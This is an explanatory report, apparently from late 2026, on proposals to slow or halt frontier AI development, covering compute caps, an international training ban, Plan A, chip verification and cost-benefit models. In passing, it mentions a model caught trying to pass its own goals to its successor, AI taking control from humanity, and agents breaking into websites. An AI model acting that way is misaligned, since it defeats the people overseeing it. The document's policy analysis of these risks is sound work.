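To calculate capability, several earlier takeoff models instead multiply all the computing a laboratory has ever used for training by its current software efficiency. The choice of method matters little while computing grows smoothly, but a great deal after a sudden cut.

Suppose a laboratory has put 1,000 units of computing into training, all at a software efficiency of 1, so its capability is 1,000. Its efficiency then doubles. If it trains with 100 more units, its capability rises by 200. Cutting that additional training to 10 units also cuts the gain tenfold, to 20.

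Under the older method, capability rises to 1,100 × 2, or 2,200, without the cut and to 1,010 × 2, or 2,020, with it. The cut appears to reduce the laboratory's progress by only 15%, because the method counts new software as if it improved training runs that finished years ago. Under models of this kind, even a tenfold cut therefore appears to slow progress by half or less. Reducing the past total tenfold as well would overstate the loss, because capability would drop from 1,000 to 100 overnight even though the laboratory still had its models.

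The newer method treats all training as a single run that never restarts, which favours the laboratory whose computing was cut. Real laboratories sometimes need a fresh pretraining run to use a new network design, and a run that took three months with all their chips would take 30 months with a tenth of them. The real slowdown could therefore be somewhat larger than sixfold.

Other assumptions make the estimated slowdown too large. In the model, the laboratory must cut experiments, AI researchers and training equally, even if a different split would work better. The formula for E omits better scaffolding, which can improve a finished model without new training. The formula for N omits the extra AI researchers that more efficient software could run on the remaining chips. These omissions matter less if experiments are the main limit on research, as the model assumes.

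### Whether small experiments would survive a cut

The value of m depends partly on how much computing new ideas need. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett estimated the total computation used to develop it and the capacity of the hardware. He concluded that caps on computing alone were unlikely to slow such innovation much.

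Barnett's result is evidence about a cap on the size of a project. A laboratory with a tenth of its chips could still run most individual experiments of this kind, but fewer of them, and it would have less computing to check whether a promising idea works at full scale. The result therefore makes a tenfold loss of research effort less likely but is compatible with a fourfold loss.

A fixed limit would also become stricter over time. Barnett found that computing requirements doubled each year among innovations that used substantial resources. If that continued, work that needs a tenth of the permitted amount today would reach the limit in a little over three years.

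### When computing grows more slowly

A cap could also slow the growth of research computing without reducing the amount already in use. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth would affect METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, while research computing also grew at a steady rate.

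In their model, the time horizon depends on training computing multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, and computing is the only input to those experiments that matters. Since ideas get harder to find, algorithms can keep improving at a steady rate only if computing for experiments keeps growing. After a transition, the relation is

growth of algorithms = (λ/β) × growth of computing for experiments

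Both causes of longer time horizons therefore depend on the growth of computing. If that growth rate halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon, which then doubles every 14 months instead of every seven. Going from one-hour tasks to 128-hour tasks takes seven doublings, so it would take 98 months instead of 49.

This rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge. If large amounts of AI labour could replace experiments, which Forethought considered possible, progress could continue with little growth in computing. Including human labour also weakens the result. In an extension of the model, suppose λ/β is 1, people and computing matter equally to research, and both have grown at the same rate. If only the growth of computing halves, progress slows to about 63% of its old rate instead of 50%.

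Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the theory on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family were trained with nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of computing. If the theory is right, multiplying the computing by a given factor should always lengthen the time horizon by the same proportion. They estimated the Qwen models' time horizons from benchmark scores and measured the Llama models' directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

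Across 30 data points, a single slope explained about 91% of the variation within the families. The gains levelled off for the largest models, perhaps because the Llama developers had used the same training data for every size. Correcting for this raised the share explained to 95%. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the evidence decisive, since it comes from only two families. The test also held algorithms constant, so it could not show whether computing alone drives improvements in algorithms.

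The forecasts use OpenAI's spending projections, in which computing grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* also predicts a slowdown. On these projections, AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the old trend implies. It would reach 80% seven years later than the old trend implies. The delay is longer at 80% because that milestone comes later, so more of the remaining progress happens in the slow period.

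METR's work at Anthropic suggests that progress has sped up since the paper appeared, so its dates may be too late. Unlike the simulations of a tenfold cut, the paper's model doesn't estimate how quickly one laboratory would recover from a sudden loss of chips. But it does show why a laboratory that resumed normal growth after such a loss would be in a much better position than one that could never grow.

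### Companies that already have a tenth of the computing

Some developers already work with about a tenth of the computing that their larger competitors use. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The best Chinese models have nevertheless stayed about seven months behind the best American ones, so Chinese developers are progressing faster than a sixth of the American pace.

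This doesn't contradict the simulations, because the Chinese companies' computing keeps growing. If research computing triples every year, a company with a tenth of the leader's computing has as much as the leader had about 2.1 years earlier. If it worked alone with similar methods, it would progress at the same rate as the leader, about 2.1 years behind.

The actual gap is smaller partly because these companies learn from the leaders' models and methods. ChinaTalk also points out that each step up in capability takes several times more computing than the last, so a laboratory that gives up a large share of its chips falls behind less than the share suggests.

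### How a cap would work

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed a cap of this kind in August 2026. American frontier companies would have to use at least 70% of their computing to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. That would leave at most 5% for improving capabilities, including experiments, training and AI researchers. Companies could keep earning money from most of their chips.

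If a company had been using half its computing for capabilities, going down to 5% would be a tenfold cut. But the AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of computing would, so the cut would effectively be only fivefold. With β at 1 and research effort falling in the same proportion as in the earlier example (λ at 0.6), the slowdown would be a factor of about 3.6 instead of 6.3.

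A percentage limit also lets research computing grow with the company's total computing. If the total tripled every year, 5% of it would equal the original 50% after about 2.1 years. Keeping research computing at a tenth of its original size would require an absolute limit or a shrinking percentage. The AI Futures Project wants the government to track capabilities, perhaps with the Epoch Capabilities Index and some private benchmarks, and adjust the percentages if progress is too fast or too slow.

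The simplest version would require companies to use all their computing for outside customers, which would stop frontier training completely. The AI Futures Project sees this as a stopgap until better rules are ready. Under this requirement, companies could still stockpile training data for later use, and their staff could find ways to run existing models more efficiently.

According to the proposal, aggressive limits should start by the time AI can fully automate coding, which its authors' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. The authors disagree about whether to impose such limits immediately, but they all favour an early trial of more moderate limits, so that companies and auditors can learn how to apply them. They think the most useful trial would reserve 5–20% of computing for safety research.

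A cap in one country could not last indefinitely if rivals abroad ignored it. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. A capped laboratory slowed sixfold would make about two months of normal progress in a year.

### What the auditors would count

Auditors with extensive access inside each company would check how it used its chips. A customer could use a company's model to produce training data for that company, and this would look like ordinary business. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data from outside or to train on customers' data. It thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh, but would still prefer auditors.

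Safety research is harder to define, because much of it also improves capabilities. The proposal avoids the need for a definition by making companies publish the code and results. A company that used this computing to improve capabilities would pay the full cost and share the benefit with every competitor. But the publication requirement might lead companies to keep their best models and production code out of the experiments, which would make the safety research less useful.

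The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a safety minimum of about 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies spent it all on capabilities. The minimum would rise towards 25% once the rules produced useful safety work without much progress in capabilities. Auditors could approve exceptions for sensitive details, such as a model's design. Alternatively, companies could keep the research private, and auditors could estimate how much it would help the companies' frontier models.

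A cap on total research computing is harder to evade than a limit on a single training run. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* notes that some training methods improve models much more than others for the same amount of computing. Developers also use computing outside the main training stages, for example to train a small model on a larger one's outputs. Tools such as web search can also make a finished model more capable. A total cap would cover the computing used outside the main training stages, but companies would still have a strong incentive to move their permitted computing to the most productive methods.

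### Caps or capability thresholds

Amodei's proposed law would use capability thresholds to block only models whose safety had not kept up. Such a rule has little downside while models are safe, whereas a cap slows research even if nobody has found a danger. Fist, Khan and colleagues also favour thresholds in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They would first define when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. The government would encourage a shift to less risky work, which their think tank, IFP, calls pacing, only if a company passed that point. They want any policy to do little harm if those risks never appear, and they are not certain that slowing down would do more good than harm.

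In their statement of 30 November, OpenAI leaders Altman and Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Regulators would need to measure abilities beyond those of any human, which is harder than counting chips.

In August, the AI Futures Project regarded limits based on safety evidence as the ideal. Several independent assessors would estimate the risk a company was about to take, and the government would set a maximum. As an example, the authors suggested limiting each of three companies to an average risk of about 1% a month that AI permanently takes control from humanity. If those risks were independent, the combined risk over a year would be about 30%. The authors called the limit "enormously high" but thought even this might be hard to meet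 during an intelligence explosion.

They gave two main reasons for preferring such limits. A constant percentage cap provides most of its extra time early in the takeoff, but they would rather have that time later, when the danger is greater and AI can help more with safety research. A risk limit also rewards specific precautions. For example, if a company caught a model trying to pass its own goals to its successor, the best response would be to withdraw that model, but a cap gives the company no reason to do so.

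Nobody can yet measure these risks reliably. Assessors would have to predict the behaviour of systems that do not exist, under pressure from companies that want a favourable answer. A government could also use contested judgements to punish a company it disliked. Auditors can check a percentage more objectively, and the same percentage applies to every company. However, a company with few customers would find the 70% minimum harder to meet.

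By December, the AI Futures Project favored caps for now. Lifland disagreed with Amodei about thresholds and cited the project's recent post, *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. The August proposal had already warned that risk limits would take longer to prepare and could be hard to apply well, so the change is smaller than it looks. Lifland still wants the government to be able to block dangerous training and releases. He expects disputed decisions and "many huge problems", but considers this better than letting companies judge the risks of their own work.

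## An international halt

A cap that binds only American companies can last no longer than their lead over China, so a halt of several years would need other countries to join. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that the United States could pause alone for about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They expect that if China paused too but nobody else did, the next developer would catch up within a couple of years.

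Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, drafted a full agreement that would stop frontier training until developers can build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would begin with a shorter pause, put all AI development under joint American and Chinese supervision, and then let progress resume slowly.

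### Training limits in the draft agreement

The draft agreement limits how many arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. The last column of the table gives the time each training run would take on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, under fairly optimistic assumptions.

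| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Any model, up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed | Up to 7 days |
| New model, 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it | 7 days to 2 years |
| New model, over 10^24 | Forbidden | Over 2 years |
| Further training of an older model, over 10^23 | Forbidden | Over 73 days |

The upper limit is strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, three times what the agreement would allow. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models were already above the limit. People could keep using these models, many of which anyone can download, but could not train them much further.

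The rules on chips make the limits on training enforceable. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into facilities open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. A smaller, undeclared cluster would take two years to reach the upper limit on training. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.

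The agreement would also ban research on better general training methods, ways to spread training over many small sites, and faster AI chips. Companies could keep running existing models for customers and developing AI for specific purposes such as medical diagnosis. A technical body could approve larger training runs for uses it considered safe, including self-driving cars.

The United States and China would govern the agreement, and each could veto any decision, so a limit would stay the same if they disagreed about changing it. A deadlock would prolong the halt, but it could also stop the two countries from tightening a limit that had become too loose. The head of the technical body could make urgent changes, but these would last only 30 days.

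The draft sets no end date. Possible conditions for lifting the restrictions include several years of success in solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods work, and a single AI project under global supervision. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could go as far as disrupting its project.

### A pause followed by joint supervision

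The AI Futures Project published Plan A on 9 July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The plan is a year-by-year story in which the American and Chinese governments act wisely and superintelligence arrives in 2040. In the story, it would have arrived in 2030 without their intervention. *AI 2040*, the project's announcement of the plan, describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

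The plan in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* begins with each country declaring its computing infrastructure and the whole world pausing new training runs. After long negotiations, training resumes under "Total Research Transparency", which requires frontier companies to publish their algorithms. According to *Total research transparency would be nice*, the two countries would also use this openness to work out the rules, since each could see all of the other's AI research.

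Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, explains the later steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. In the early 2030s, existing companies train new models in data centres that both countries can audit. A ceiling limits the models' capabilities, and both countries raise it at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, the countries pause again when AI systems are about as capable as the most gifted people. Billions of copies of these systems then work on alignment inside secure data centres. Once people are confident that they are aligned, around 2040 in the story, the systems may go on to build superintelligence.

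Plan A therefore has no fixed limit on training operations like the one in the draft agreement. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would monitor all computing but lacks procedures for making decisions. This is a serious gap, because the two countries would have to agree repeatedly on how far to raise the ceiling.

Alexander gives several reasons not to make the halt longer. Agreements break down. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, and the last American–Russian treaty on nuclear arsenals expired in 2026. Someone might be training AI on hidden chips, and better technology makes cheating easier every year. A long delay would also leave people without AI's help against other dangers, such as engineered pandemics.

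### Finding hidden chips

Anthropic's argument that a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo applies more to small runs than to large ones. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s from its size and power use, and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be very hard to find. On the assumptions in the table, 1,000 hidden H100s could reach the forbidden 10^24 operations in 12 days, but would need more than three years to reach 10^26.

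The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips, mostly from power use and chip companies' sales records. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculates that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage. The plan itself takes about a decade, so if that estimate is a few years too high, a cheating country could gain that advantage before the plan is finished.

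Inspectors would also have to check what the declared chips are doing. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow network cables can prevent large-scale training. Inspectors could measure power use and heat, or rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. Under the draft agreement, operators would have to switch off chips that inspectors could not check.

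Some of this technology is not ready. Alexander expects suitable monitoring equipment to take one or two years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for built-in chip controls that could withstand tampering by a government. They think inspectors would need continuous access to the data centres until those controls are ready.

Critics have called such controls a global surveillance state. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander compares Plan A's chip rules with American controls on medicines such as Xanax, which also require manufacturers and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. He guesses the chip rules would raise chip prices by a few percent.

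This comparison is fair for chips but doesn't cover the draft agreement's research ban. To enforce that ban, governments would track the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do the banned research, interview them and encourage whistleblowers. The closest American precedent is the law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret as soon as anyone produces it, and the courts have never settled whether that law is constitutional. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse such powers, but think it more dangerous to let a few people control a superintelligence.

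### Whether algorithms would keep improving

Better algorithms would gradually weaken any fixed limit. If software efficiency kept tripling every year, a trend that Scher and colleagues also cite, then after one year about five chips could do what 16 did when the halt began, and after three years a single chip would be enough. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

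Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a halt, because researchers could run fewer large experiments. The growth law for software gives a rough idea of the effect. If β is 1 and research effort stays constant, software efficiency grows by the same amount each year instead of the same percentage:

S = 1 + 1.1 × t / m

S is software efficiency relative to the start of the halt, t is the number of years since then, and m is the factor by which software progress slows when the halt begins. The 1.1 corresponds to threefold annual growth before the halt. If the halt only stops research effort from growing, m is 1 and software is 6.5 times as efficient after five years. If the loss of large experiments also cuts the rate of progress to a quarter, m is 4 and software is only 2.4 times as efficient. Without a halt, it would be 243 times as efficient at the old pace.

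The right value of m is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important past advances helped large training runs most, which suggests that small experiments would miss a lot. But Barnett found that many useful innovations needed little computing, which suggests that researchers could still achieve a good deal.

The formula also assumes that AI systems do not take over the research. Both proposals let companies keep running existing models, and those models could look for better algorithms. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. A year later, Chen and colleagues' agents were inventing useful training methods. Inspectors can tell training from ordinary use by the traffic between chips, but to know whether a model was doing forbidden research, they would have to examine what it was writing. The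 draft concedes that such checks would be more invasive. This supports the draft's case for stopping early, but it also means the agreement, designed in 2025, may no longer be strict enough.

Developers could improve existing models too. The draft's definition of restricted training methods leaves out techniques that don't change a model's parameters, such as better prompts. Small training runs can also have large effects, as they did on alignment in Chen and colleagues' trial with Opus 4.8. But making a model more capable may take much more training.

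### How much computing would accumulate

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the performance of the largest AI clusters grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year between 2019 and 2025. If a halt stopped training for two years but companies kept building clusters at this rate, the largest would be about 6 times (2.5 × 2.5) as powerful at the restart, an increase known as the compute overhang. A company could use all of this added power in its first new training run, with no intermediate models to test for danger.

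An overhang also reduces how much time the halt gains. At the old rates, computing grows 2.5 times a year and software efficiency three times, so their product, effective computing, grows 7.5 times a year. Without a halt, it would be 56 times its starting level after two years. If it has reached only E times that level when the halt ends, then

delay in years = ln(56 / E) / ln(7.5)

The table applies this formula to four versions of a two-year halt. It leaves out the time needed to train the first new model and assumes that progress then continues at the old rates.

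| During the two years | Effective computing at the restart | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chips accumulate, and algorithms improve as before | 56 times | None |
| Chips accumulate, and research effort stops growing | 20 times | 6 months |
| Chips accumulate, and algorithms start at a quarter of their old pace | 9.7 times | 10 months |
| Clusters stop growing, and algorithms start at a quarter of their old pace | 1.5 times | 21 months |

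A halt that covers only training could therefore delay AI development by much less time than the halt lasts. Even the delays in the table may shrink after the restart, because researchers would have more chips and could still find the ideas they missed.

Governments could prevent much of the overhang by limiting chip production. The draft agreement would let the United States and China cap the number of AI chips made each year, allowing for replacements and modest growth. The ban on research into faster chips would also help, since replacements could be no better than the chips they replaced. But these limits would also restrict the computing available to run existing models.

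Governments could also avoid a sudden jump by raising the training limit gradually, as in Plan A. Suppose the largest cluster is 6.25 times as powerful as the largest permitted run requires, and clusters keep growing 2.5 times a year. If governments let the largest run grow fourfold each year, developers would need almost four years to use up the overhang. The agreement would have to last that long, even though any country that left it could use the accumulated chips at once.

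This is one reason the AI Futures Project cares so much about how a slowdown works. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's creators, estimates the chance of a "great future" at 95% with ten years of Plan A carried out well, 50% with ten years of strict computing caps and no exception for safety research, and 20% with no slowdown. These are one person's judgements, and the first assumes that governments carry out a very complicated plan well.

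### One request that failed and one that worked

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No major laboratory announced that it would comply. Google disclosed in May that it was training Gemini, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but the company was following its own schedule, and it continued other work on GPT-4.

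Biologists had managed a voluntary halt half a century earlier. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried about giving bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and about inserting genes from animal viruses, including ones that cause cancer. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk. Scher and colleagues note that the resulting guidelines still ruled out some especially dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms.

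The two requests differed in several ways that probably mattered:

- **Who asked.** Berg and his colleagues were leaders of the field and were giving up their own experiments. The 2023 letter came from a campaigning organisation, and the heads of the leading laboratories did not sign it.
- **What had to stop.** The biologists postponed a few experiments and could continue most of their research. The AI companies would have had to postpone their next main product.
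- **How it would end.** Berg's group called for a conference to decide what to do next. The 2023 letter wanted laboratories to develop shared safety rules during the pause, but six months was short for that and the companies had no agreed way to judge the result.
- **Money and rivalry.** Most of the biologists worked at universities and depended on public funders, who could later enforce the guidelines. Genentech, the first major company built on the technique, dates from 1976. By 2023, AI companies were competing for billions of dollars.

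Neither halt included inspections. The biologists could rely on trust because their field was small and nobody gained much by cheating for a few months. A country that secretly continued AI research during a halt might gain a decisive military advantage, so the DNA moratorium is weak evidence that an AI halt would hold without inspections. The moratorium does show that researchers can stop promising work before anyone has been harmed, and that a halt is easier to accept when it covers specific experiments and leads to a decision.

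### The disagreement in late 2026

On 30 November, Amodei called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he did not reject every agreement with China. He welcomed the White House's work on an incident hotline between the two countries. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that he said any agreement with an authoritarian government must deal with the risk of secret cheating.

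The immediate pause that Lifland wants would gain time and show China that America was serious. The two countries could then negotiate either Plan A or "Plan S", his name for Scher and colleagues' agreement. If talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without falling behind.

This strategy could fail because the talks might take longer than the year or so that the AI Futures Project thinks China would need to catch up. Scher and colleagues mention that the United States and the Soviet Union needed nine years of intermittent talks to agree on the START nuclear treaty of 1991. Supporters of Plan A hope to start with a crude emergency deal and improve it later. Governments might also negotiate faster if they believed their survival was at stake.

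An American pause could also affect China's willingness to sign an agreement, but Alexander and Lifland disagree about the direction, and neither prediction has been tested. According to Alexander, China would have a reason to accept Plan A because it is behind, and an enforced tie would be better than losing. If American companies had already stopped, China could close the gap by carrying on, which would make an early agreement less attractive. Lifland expects a pause to make China more willing, because Chinese leaders may refuse to negotiate a slowdown while they suspect that America only wants to hold them back.

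The two sides also differ on how long safety work will take. Amodei expects an extra year or two to help a great deal, whereas Lifland does not believe researchers are that close to knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. Democratic countries might gain enough time from their existing lead if Amodei is right, but if Lifland is right, only an international agreement could provide it, however difficult to negotiate.

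Fist and colleagues, who are undecided about slowing down, want the government to develop verification technology now and prepare for international cooperation. They would also try to extend the American lead to gain time and a stronger negotiating position. Preparing early makes sense even for people who oppose a halt, because inspection equipment that takes years to develop won't be ready if work on it starts during a crisis.

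### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Neither the United States nor China has proposed a halt. After President Trump and President Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the two countries announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China calls them an AI dialogue. Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for all AI, so the American name does not mean the talks are mainly about systems far more capable than people. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but did not adopt it.

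In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, he expected the countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. He did not mention limits on training, chips or research.

Even the warning channel needs more work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. He suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country.

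Experts who spoke to VOA did not expect the talks to cover comprehensive rules for AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be nearly as much as relations between the two countries allowed, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. He still thought talking could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence in each other. Scher and colleagues also propose starting with confidence-building and more openness, but their plan would then require each country to declare its chips and let the other inspect them.

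## What a halt would cost and what it would buy

Whether a halt is worth negotiating depends on what people would lose during it and how much safer AI would be at the end. Everyone would wait longer for the medical and economic benefits of more advanced AI. Companies and investors would lose revenue, and anyone who stopped alone would fall behind those who carried on.

The economic loss from a halt could be large. *The A.I. Dilemma*, by the Stanford economist Chad Jones (2023), considers a case in which AI raises the growth of consumption from 2% to 10% a year. If a halt delayed that change by a year, people would be about 7% poorer at every later date than without the halt, for as long as the fast growth lasted. Jones chose a high growth rate to give AI the benefit of the doubt.

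A company that stops training can still sell its existing models, so it loses only the extra revenue that new ones would have brought. Some of that revenue goes to rivals instead, so society doesn't lose it. Society does lose from idle data centres and cancelled projects. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom also warns that a pause could cause a recession and make people more pessimistic, which could lead to more conflict.

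Falling behind always hurts the company or country that stops developing AI, but it harms the public only if the new leader is less careful or more likely to misuse its power.

### What existing models could still do

People could keep using existing models even if all AI research halted. Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, lists improvements that would still be possible if only frontier training stopped. Developers could fine-tune released models, write better software around them and run them more efficiently, and firms could reorganise their work to make better use of them. Guthmann had not seen a great analysis of how much of AI's benefit would be lost in a halt, and gives no estimate.

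A halt could even bring some benefits sooner if, as IFP suggests, the freed chips and staff went to applied systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins. In his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, says narrow or less autonomous systems could deliver many of the benefits of more dangerous ones, though probably fewer than supporters of this approach hope.

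### A break-even sum for people alive today

About 62 million people die each year, or 170,000 a day. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a fraction f of those deaths. Postponing it by a year then costs 62f million lives. With 8.2 billion people alive, a one-point rise in the percentage chance that everyone dies costs 82 million lives on average. A year's delay therefore saves lives overall if it lowers that chance by more than

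62f million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.76f percentage points

f should include only deaths that superintelligence could prevent and existing models could not. If existing models could prevent 20% of deaths and superintelligence 80%, f is 0.6 and the break-even point is about 0.45 points. A halt would still lead to more deaths if new medicines were introduced slowly, because a year's delay moves the whole schedule back by a year.

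The relevant delay is to AI's benefits, and it can be much shorter than the halt. The table applies the sum to measures from earlier sections, using the upper end of the AI Futures Project's estimates for the first three.

| Measure | Delay | Break-even point if f = 1 | Break-even point if f = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run starts six weeks late | 3 days | 0.006 points | 0.0006 points |
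| 14-day waiting period | 4 weeks | 0.06 points | 0.006 points |
| 90-day waiting period | 5 months | 0.3 points | 0.03 points |
| Any halt that delays AI by a year | 1 year | 0.76 points | 0.08 points |
| Plan A (superintelligence in 2040, not 2030) | 10 years | 7.6 points | 0.76 points |

A short delay is worthwhile even if it improves safety only slightly. The ten-year delay would have to improve safety much more, but one of Plan A's creators expects the plan to make a "great future" 75 percentage points more likely than no slowdown would. If only about a tenth of that difference came from a lower risk of extinction, Plan A would break even.

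The calculation treats all deaths as equal, although most of the people who die during a delay are old. If AI gave each of them ten more years, while extinction took an average of 40 years from everyone, the break-even point for a year's delay would fall to about 0.19 points. If AI also greatly improved everyone's life, delay would do more harm.

This estimate also leaves out lesser catastrophes and the danger that a halt itself creates. Removing a 10% chance of a disaster that kills 1% of people would save 8.2 million lives on average, as many as lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. If a halt raised the chance that everyone died in some other way by 0.5 points, it would have to lower the risk from AI by 1.26 points to break even.

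Bostrom lists many ways a pause could do harm. Work might move to less careful developers, or into secret military projects if governments exempted national security. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later. The agencies enforcing a pause could become oppressive, or a temporary ban could become permanent.

### Bostrom's argument for a short, late pause

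Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He considers only the interests of people alive today. In his simplest model, they have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If building it goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once.

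If the only choice is between launching now and never, launching gives people more expected years of life whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance of catastrophe. That is true for any x below 97.1%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33.3%.

Governments and companies could also wait while research makes AI safer. Bostrom's formula for the best delay is

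t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the chance of catastrophe today, r is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after superintelligence. If the formula gives a negative number, waiting does not help. The table shows some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk today: 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
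|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The yearly fall in risk is a share of the remaining risk, so a 10% fall takes a 20% risk to 18%. The longest delays come when safety research progresses at a moderate pace, because waiting gains little when progress is slow and a short wait is enough when it is fast.

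Bostrom then lets the rate of safety progress change over time. He expects a "safety windfall" once developers have the actual system, because they can test it and use it to help with the research. In one scenario, the risk falls 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. A pause of 1.3 years would then cut a 20% risk to about 10.5%, and under his other assumptions that is the best length. If the initial risk is 5%, the best length is under four months.

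He advises reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before using it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He prefers that a leading developer use some of its lead for this pause, because that needs no new enforcement agency and the pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he does not think the models alone justify any particular policy.

Modest changes to the assumptions can reverse the results. When the risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, launching now is the best option in the table. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best delay is 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, launching now is best again. An effective treatment for ageing that did not need advanced AI would also justify a longer wait, because fewer people would die in the meantime.

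The death rate may matter even more. Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, to give them an average of 40 more years, but the current world death rate is only 0.76%. When the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, his rate gives a best delay of eight months, while the current rate gives about 11 years. The true best delay is somewhat shorter than 11 years, because today's population will die faster as it ages, but much longer than eight months.

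### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Bostrom's model mainly weighs extra years of life against the risk of extinction. Jones began with extra consumption. In his first model, every year of using advanced AI raises consumption by about 10% but carries a 1% chance of ending humanity. He made up the 1% for illustration. It is worth continuing as long as

value of a year of life / yearly consumption < growth rate / yearly risk of extinction

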